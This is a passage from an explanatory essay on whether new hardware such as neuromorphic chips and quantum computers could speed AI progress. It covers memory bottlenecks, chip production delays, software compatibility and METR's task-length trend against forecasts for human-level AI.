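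Some neuromorphic designs could avoid this bottleneck. IBM's NorthPole keeps all its memory on the chip, so it needs no high-bandwidth memory, and it is made with an older process that doesn't take up capacity at the newest factories. Avoiding the bottleneck may be a better reason to build such chips than their energy use, although nobody has tested this by producing them in large numbers. The drawback is that a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need more than 2,200 NorthPole chips.

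Cheaper memory might also reduce the compute needed for training. The commenter who disputed Byrnes's figures estimated that the brain's language areas learn with 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP, while GPT-3 needed 3 × 10²³ FLOP and almost 1,000 times as much text. The commenter thinks the brain works like a very large network trained on little data. GPUs are short of memory, so developers train smaller networks on much more text.

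If that's right, huge sparse networks might learn more from each example, given hardware that could store and train them. Byrnes doubts that the brain's size explains its intelligence. Testing the idea at scale would take a machine that can train such networks.

### How long new hardware would take

New hardware has to compete with the GPUs on sale when it arrives. Suppose a chip in development offers ten times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs. If it took five years to reach the market, GPUs would be four times better at the current rate of improvement, and the chip's advantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. If it took ten years, GPUs would be 16 times better and the chip would be behind. Its designers would have to improve it as fast as GPUs improve to keep their lead.

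Production takes time too. According to a forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, a shortage of the machines that print the smallest circuits will hold back new chip factories until at least 2030. A design that uses older processes might avoid this delay, but it would give up the energy savings of smaller transistors.

Software is another source of delay. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that specialised chips took over Bitcoin mining because every machine repeats the same calculation. But AI researchers keep changing the design of their networks, so a chip that suits one kind of network may not run the next. BrainChip's AKD1000, for example, can't run attention.

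Quantum computers are further from being useful here. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM planned an error-corrected machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029, compared with 10,000 in Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical computer. No published estimate shows a machine of IBM's planned size training a useful language model faster than GPUs.

AI may change a great deal before then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length has reached up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double seven more times by the end of 2028, before IBM's machine would arrive, and reach about 3,500 hours,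 or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Trends this fast may not last, and success on software tasks is not the same as human-level ability in general.

Most current forecasts for human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the early dates are right, hardware that isn't yet in mass production will probably come too late to matter. Later dates would give new hardware more time to contribute, especially if progress on GPUs slows.

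### Indirect routes

A quantum computer could help AI without running any part of it. For example, its simulations might help researchers find a material for faster or more efficient chips. But engineers would then have to make the material, build reliable transistors from it and adapt a factory to produce them. Any gain would appear as better performance per dollar in ordinary chips, probably years after the discovery.

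AI could also speed up the development of new hardware by writing the missing software for neuromorphic chips or searching for better designs. Researchers already rely heavily on AI for programming. In the period that Epoch AI analysed in October 2026, the value of coding agents' work at OpenAI, measured at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Such help could shorten the software delay considerably, but it would do less for factories, which need physical equipment.

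According to the Dwarkesh Podcast website, computing should eventually become cheap because robots will be able to build computers from raw materials such as sand and copper. Robots that capable would probably depend on very advanced AI, in which case the AI would come before the cheap hardware.
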